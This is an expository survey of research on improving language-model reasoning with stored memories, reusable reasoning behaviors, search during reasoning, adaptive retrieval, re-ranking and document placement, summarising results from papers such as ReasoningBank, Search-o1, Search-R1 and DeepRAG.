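An agent that browses websites or repairs software can build a store of problem-solving notes while it works. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent judged whether it had succeeded at each task and wrote down up to three strategies or warnings. For a new task, it retrieved the notes from the most similar earlier one. On WebArena, a set of 684 web tasks, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. An analysis of token use put the increase at about 4%. On real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, success rose from 34.2% to 38.8%. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded less often when it retrieved more notes, at 49.7% with notes from one earlier task and 44.4% with notes from four.

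Ouyang and colleagues also let the agent make up to five attempts at each shopping task and choose the best. Without memory, success rose from 39.0% to 42.2%, or 1.4 percentage points per doubling of attempts. With memory, it rose from 49.7% to 52.4%, or 1.2 points per doubling. Memory again raised success rates but did not increase the gain from extra attempts. In a third version, the agent compared its five attempts before writing its notes, and success rose from 49.7% to 55.1%, or 2.3 points per doubling.

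The third version is the best evidence here for a steeper curve, but the evidence is weak. Its advantage over ordinary memory at five attempts is 2.7 points, or about five tasks out of 187. Five attempts added 13.4 points of coverage without memory and 12.4 with the improved notes, so the notes did not make further attempts more likely to solve new tasks.

A later study, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage for this kind of memory when agents had comparable token budgets. It compared an agent using ReasoningBank for up to 10 steps per task with a plain agent allowed 15. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of WebArena tasks and used fewer tokens than the agent with memory, which completed 39.3%. The plain agent also did better with two other models, and the two agents tied on a set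 of office tasks.

Extra steps do not fully explain the result, because a plain agent limited to 10 steps still completed about 41% of tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues think newer models may already know much of what such notes contain. The 10-step limit may also have hurt the agent with memory, since Ouyang and colleagues had allowed 30. Other kinds of memory may do better. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), using a store of corrections from earlier tasks gave scores roughly 4 to 30 points above those of a control that used its compute for extra attempts. None of these tests covers a store built in advance, such as Reasoning Memory's.

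### Reusing steps to shorten the reasoning

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues at Meta (2025) used procedures mainly to save tokens. They had a reasoning model review its own solutions to 60 older AIME problems and write 1,457 short reminders, called behaviors. One behavior is to count possibilities digit by digit so as not to miss or repeat any. With relevant behaviors in the prompt, models matched or improved on their usual accuracy in mathematics with up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens. A 46% saving is equivalent to about 0.9 doublings of compute, not counting the compute used to process the longer prompt.

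In another experiment, the model retried AIME problems using behaviors drawn from its own earlier attempts at the same problem, while the baseline revised a single earlier attempt. The method's advantage grew as the budget for the new answer rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, reaching up to 10%. However, the behaviors came from 16 earlier attempts per problem, so the method had used far more compute than the baseline before it started the new answer.

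The handbook includes behaviors drawn from wrong solutions as well as right ones. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that a stored procedure can preserve a flawed assumption or a shortcut that worked on only one benchmark, after the evidence behind it is gone.

### Later tests of stored solutions

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan, 2026) found that stored solutions hardly helped with new problems. The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, supplying three worked solutions from a store of 2,000 with each problem. The best search method raised accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2%, which could be chance, and general lessons without answers lowered it slightly. A majority vote among five attempts gained 3.4 points. Stored solutions clearly helped only when the old problem was almost identical to the new one. These results are compatible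 with Reasoning Memory's, because the model was not a reasoning model and the store was much smaller than Reasoning Memory's 32 million procedures. Reasoning Memory may have helped more because a store that large contains a close match more often.

*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma et al., 2026) tested stronger models. The researchers took an older Gemini model's reasoning on 59,000 problems and had a cheap model rewrite it as short guides, in three versions that cost at most $27 each. GPT-5 received the three most relevant guides with each question. On 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.3% with the best version, a gain of four problems. Across three benchmarks, the average cost per question fell by about 15% with the best version for each benchmark. Choosing the best version after seeing the results overstates the benefit,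 but every version raised GPT-5's average score, by 1.9 to 3.9 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much more on AIME, from 53.3% to 83.3%, though its average cost per question rose. Without guides, some of its attempts failed because they reached the 16,000-token limit. On one problem, all eight stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With guides that warned of likely mistakes, seven of eight succeeded.

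These guides helped GPT-5 even though they came from an older model, so a store can help without drawing on a stronger model. The source still matters a great deal. On the same 59,000 problems, unedited reasoning from the older Gemini model raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's AIME score to 80.0%, while reasoning from gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 45.0%. The effects of ordinary documents were just as unpredictable. Passages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, lowered the AIME scores of all three models tested, but passages from GitHub raised GPT-5's score to 91.7%, the same as with unedited Gemini reasoning.

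## Searching for documents while reasoning

Reasoning Memory gives the model one hint at the start of each attempt. But a model may discover only partway through a question that it needs a fact it can't recall. If it can search while reasoning, it can look for the fact at that point. The BrowseComp-Plus test showed that searching can help where thinking alone does not, but it did not show how a model should decide when to search, or how much extra searching helps.

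### The loop in Search-o1

On GPQA science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "perhaps" an average of more than 30 times per answer. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) took such words as a sign of missing knowledge and built a system that lets the model search whenever it detects a gap.

One of their examples asks how many carbon atoms are in the product of a three-step chemical reaction. The model needs the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde but is unsure of it, so it writes a short search query between two special markers. Software pauses the model, sends the query to Bing and collects the top ten results. Inserting whole web pages would interrupt the reasoning with irrelevant text, so the same model reads them in a separate step, along with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short note with the relevant information. The software inserts the note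 and the model continues, searching again if it finds another gap. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes a similar loop as common practice, with an extra action that summarises the history when it gets too long.

The table compares four ways of using QwQ-32B-Preview. The last two columns are averages, one over two sets of questions that need one fact and the other over four sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts from several documents.

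| Method | GPQA | Programming | One fact | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 58.1% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Retrieving once at the start | 58.6% | 24.1% | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Searching during reasoning, without notes | 61.6% | 26.8% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| Search-o1 | 63.6% | 33.0% | 48.7% | 44.0% |

Searching during reasoning helped most on multi-hop questions, where the first document often contains the name to search for next. On questions that need one fact, it was barely better than retrieving once. On GPQA, the gain over reasoning alone was 11 questions out of 198. In programming, retrieval lowered accuracy unless the model condensed the results first, and even then accuracy did not improve.

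Search-o1 also uses more compute than the other methods, because the model has to read the pages and write the notes. None of the baselines used that extra compute for more reasoning or attempts, so the table does not show the gain at equal compute. The loop seems to require a model that already reasons well. Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional model, scored 47.0% on GPQA when it could search during its reasoning and 47.5% when it retrieved once.

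### Learning to search from right and wrong answers

Search-o1 relies on instructions in the prompt. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 models to search. The model could reason, search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for three passages at a time, and repeat until it answered. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. It included no bonus for searching, but the model searched more often as training went on.

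Training has to exclude the retrieved passages from the loss because the model did not write them. Including them lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The same-sized model scored 30.4% when it retrieved once and 20.6% with Search-o1's method, which suggests that prompting alone is not enough for a small model. The trained model outscored retrieving once by an average of about 8 points on three sets of mostly single-fact questions and 16 points on four multi-hop sets.

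Some of this advantage comes from the training rather than from repeated searching. Reinforcement learning without a search tool raised accuracy from 18.1% to 27.6%. Jin and colleagues did not test a model that had the same training but retrieved only once, so their results can't separate the two effects.

### Ways to decide when to search

Search-o1 and Search-R1 let the model decide when to search as it writes. Other systems decide by measuring the model's uncertainty from outside. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods of adaptive retrieval, which means retrieving only when the model seems to need it.

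The simplest methods use the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Their entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

If the model gives one token 95% probability and another 5%, the entropy H is about 0.3 bits. If it splits the probability equally among four tokens, H is 2 bits. A system can let the model answer from memory, compute the highest or average token entropy in the answer, and retrieve documents only if that value exceeds a threshold. It can also measure uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how similar they are.

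More elaborate systems check for uncertainty while the model is answering. FLARE retrieves when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then has the model rewrite the passage. DRAGIN does something similar but ignores common words such as "the", because uncertainty about them is weak evidence of a missing fact. Rowen runs the question in English and Chinese, or through different models, and retrieves if the answers conflict. Adaptive-RAG uses a small trained classifier to choose between no retrieval, one retrieval and several.

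Developers can also ask the model whether it needs to search, or train it to make that choice well. *DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to make the choice. The model splits a question into smaller ones and decides for each whether to search or answer from memory.

To create training examples, they tried both choices at every step. Suppose a question asks which of two films has the older director, and the model remembers one director's birth year but not the other's. Searching for both years gives the right answer, and so does searching only for the missing one. The training reward for a complete path is

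R = −C · T

where T is the cost of the searches, and C is 1 if the final answer is right and infinite if it is wrong. The best path is therefore the one that reaches the right answer with the fewest searches. Guan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate such paths, then trained it on pairs of choices so that it learned to prefer the better one at each step.

### Adaptive retrieval compared with always retrieving

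Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested every method with Llama 3.1 8B and the same collection of Wikipedia passages, using 500 questions from each of six question sets. The table averages their results over three single-fact sets and three multi-hop sets. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer. IRCoT searches after every step of reasoning until the model reaches an answer, without trying to judge uncertainty.

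| Method | One fact | Multi-hop | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest token entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Rowen (English and Chinese) | 44.9% | 30.1% | 32.4 | 7.8 |

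The simple entropy measure matched or beat every elaborate method on single-fact questions, with far fewer calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that such measures beat constant retrieval in both accuracy and efficiency, but the accuracy gain is small, at 28 more correct answers out of 3,000. The entropy method makes a fifth fewer searches than constant retrieval but almost twice as many model calls, because the model first answers from memory and then answers again if it retrieves. Since model calls usually cost more than searches, always retrieving may well be cheaper.

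The clearest benefit was on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many of the answers. Retrieving documents for every question lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. The entropy method raised it to 65.0% and searched on only 22% of questions.

On multi-hop questions, IRCoT did slightly better than any method that tried to judge when to search. Most of the gain there seems to come from searching several times rather than from choosing when to search. DRAGIN's results support this, because it had the highest average accuracy over all six sets even though its uncertainty scores were almost useless for predicting which questions the model could answer from memory. Given one question the model could answer and one it couldn't, DRAGIN's scores ranked them correctly 46% to 58% of the time, depending on the set. Average entropy did so 62% to 74% of the time.

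A learned policy may be better at judging when to retrieve. Guan and colleagues used 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, to measure how often each method correctly identified whether retrieval was necessary. They gave necessary and unnecessary cases equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. DeepRAG scored 74%, a trained classifier 65%, and TAARE, which leaves the decision to an untrained model, 52%. DeepRAG had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same set.

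With Llama 3 8B, DeepRAG averaged 47.7 across five question sets, compared with 42.1 for always retrieving. These averages combine exact-match and word-overlap scores. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DeepRAG made about 1.1 searches per question. Auto-RAG, which searches repeatedly, made 6.3 and was less than half as accurate. On WebQuestions, where the document collection often lacks the answer, DeepRAG searched on fewer than 30% of questions and scored 32.7%, compared with 22.9% for always retrieving.

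Better decisions explain only part of this. The first stage of training, which also taught the model to split up questions and read the evidence, had already raised the average to 45.4. On questions about recent events, always retrieving still scored 2.5 points higher than DeepRAG, because the model's memory was out of date.

### The returns curve for retrieval

In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Yue, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how accuracy changes as a model reads more retrieved text. The usual method at the time was to add documents to a single prompt, but accuracy soon levelled off. The researchers added two other ways to use the compute. The first put worked examples in the prompt, each with its own documents. The second, IterDRAG, also split the question into smaller questions and searched for each, in up to five rounds.

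They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on four multi-hop question sets and counted every token it read across all rounds. For each token budget, they reported the best combination of documents, examples and rounds.

| Most tokens read per question | Documents only | Documents and examples | IterDRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 39.2% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| 32,000 | 40.6% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| 128,000 | 42.2% | 44.4% | 55.2% |
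| 1 million | – | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| 5 million | – | – | 58.2% |

Yue and colleagues describe the best results as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, up to about a million tokens. In the averages above, however, IterDRAG gained about 6 points per doubling between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, less than 1 point per doubling from there to a million, and about 0.2 after that. Accuracy still flattened when the model searched in several rounds, though at a level more than 12 points higher.

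They also fitted a formula to predict the best use of a budget. In simplified form,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α · ln(k) + β · ln(m) + γ · ln(n) + c

P is accuracy, k is the number of documents, m is the number of worked examples and n is the number of rounds. The values of α and β depend on how much one document or one example helps on the task. Under this formula, doubling the number of documents multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. On question sets not used to fit the formula, the settings chosen with it reached 96.6% of the best possible performance at a budget of a million tokens.

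However, the formula can't account for documents that reduce accuracy. Accuracy peaked at between 100 and 500 documents, even though a prompt with about 1,000 contained nearly all the necessary evidence. The additional documents contained more distractions than useful facts.

### Searching too much

A model that controls its own searches can also keep searching after it stops helping. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some left out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model should decline to answer these or ask for clarification.

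They raised the cap on OpenAI's o4-mini from no searches to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven. Meanwhile, the model declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable questions. To measure the cost, Xie and colleagues calculated

cost per right response = Σ (g + 0.25 · x + 500 · s) / number of right responses

where g is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. This cost kept rising as the cap rose.

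Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and doubled the cost per correct response. The share of unanswerable questions that the models handled correctly fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The paper reports 54.7% without search, but its per-model results average 53.6%.) More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by an average of 2.5 points.

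Given the averages across the nine models, search would lower the total number of correct responses only if about 70% or more of the questions were unanswerable. The extra cost is a more general problem than fewer refusals. When o4-mini could search, raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%. That difference is far too small to distinguish from noise, especially since the grading model agreed with human annotators only 84% of the time. OpenAI's deep-research version of o4-mini cost 221 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search.

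Models also declined unanswerable questions more reliably when the retrieved documents stated that the answer was unknown or that the premise was false. Most documents record what is true, so a search for something that does not exist tends to return related material rather than a statement that it does not exist.

### Finding and ranking the right document

When accuracy has plateaued because the model lacks a fact, search can raise it if some document contains that fact and the system finds the document, recognises that it is relevant and uses it. Suppose the first search finds the right document for 80% of questions, the ranking puts it in front of the model in 70% of those cases, and the model uses it correctly 75% of the time when it sees it. The document then leads to a right answer on 42% of questions. Finding the document every time would raise that to 52.5%, and any further gain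 would have to come from better ranking or better use of the evidence.

Relevant documents are hardest to find when they share few words or surface ideas with the question. BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 real queries, tests such cases. *QReason* (2026) gives the example of a programming query whose answer depends on understanding the program's logic. In a typical system, a language model expands the query with its own reasoning, a fast search selects k candidates, and a second model, the re-ranker, sorts them by relevance.

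The usual score, nDCG@10, rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. If only one document is relevant, the score is

100 / log₂(i + 1)

where i is its position. First place scores 100, third place 50, seventh place 33, and anything below tenth place 0.

Apparaju and Gupta (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents*, used Gemini 2.5 models to test which stage of retrieval benefits most from extra compute. A stronger re-ranker added 7.5 points, and giving the re-ranker 100 candidates instead of 10 improved the score by 21%. A stronger model for expanding the query added only 1.1 points, and letting the models think for longer added very little at either stage. They recommend concentrating compute on re-ranking. The original benchmark paper, *BRIGHT* (2024), also reported a larger gain from a stronger re-ranker, with 3.1 points from GPT-4 and 1.4 from Gemini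 1.0.

Other studies disagree about whether a re-ranker should reason. *Rank1* (2025) reports that its reasoning re-rankers scored nearly twice as high as others in many cases, such as 48.8 against 24.3 on biology queries, but those models also differed in other ways. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) made a closer comparison between re-rankers of several sizes trained with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped at some sizes and on some subjects but gave no general advantage, although the reasoning version matched Rank1's score. Judging a passage's relevance may require knowledge that a larger model has but that longer reasoning does not supply.

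Reasoning about the query can still be useful. *GEM* (2026) is a model that can reason about a query before encoding it for search, and its ranking quality rose with compute to a peak of 30.1. Using another model's reasoning gave almost the same score, 30.0. This is compatible with the Gemini results, where a small model expanded queries nearly as well as a large one.

A re-ranker cannot recover a document that the first search missed, which is one reason more candidates help. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) tested a way around this limit. When the re-ranker rates a document highly, the system adds similar documents from the collection to the candidates. This improved the ranking score by up to 25.1% on the biology queries. All these studies measure the quality of the ranked list, not the accuracy of the answers a model gives after reading it.

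### Ignoring evidence after long reasoning

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that the longer a model reasons before it searches, the more often it answers wrongly even with the right document in its context.

One experiment tested three open reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, on questions that each model had failed in eight attempts without retrieval. The researchers had each model reason without searching, cut the reasoning off at a chosen length, and then let it continue until it searched once. The results always included every document needed for the answer, so a failed search could not cause an error. All three models scored lower as the reasoning before the search got longer.

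Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their measure of interference is the average, over the tokens in the retrieved documents, of

ln(attention to the earlier reasoning / attention within the documents)

This ratio rose with the length of the reasoning. It would rise somewhat in any case, because longer reasoning contains more tokens to attend to. If attention were spread evenly, reasoning eight times as long would make the ratio eight times as large.

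Wrong guesses may be another cause. The models could not answer these questions from memory, so longer reasoning gave them more chances to settle on a wrong answer before they saw the evidence. The 14-model study of factual questions found signs of that kind of confirmation bias. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

The proposed remedy, SAKE, is better evidence that position matters. It puts the retrieved documents at the start of the prompt, before any reasoning, and repeats them in their usual place after the search. The table shows Qwen3-30B's results on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

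| Position of the documents | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reasoning | 25.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| After the reasoning, twice | 26.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| At the start only | 31.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| In both places (SAKE) | 35.2 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Repeating the documents in the same place did little, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. SAKE also raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 42.7% to 51.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a set of realistic research tasks. With every search, SAKE makes the prompt longer, which takes more compute.

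Retrieving documents once, before any reasoning, avoids the problem. With Qwen3-30B, this beat ordinary searching during reasoning in eight of nine question categories, and beat SAKE in four. The ninth category was questions in which one fact leads to the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. On these, retrieving once scored 29.1, ordinary searching during reasoning scored 44.0 and SAKE scored 50.9.

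Yu and colleagues also made the search easier by limiting it to a small set of highly relevant documents. This improved the ordinary system only marginally, but it substantially improved SAKE, which also places the documents before the reasoning.
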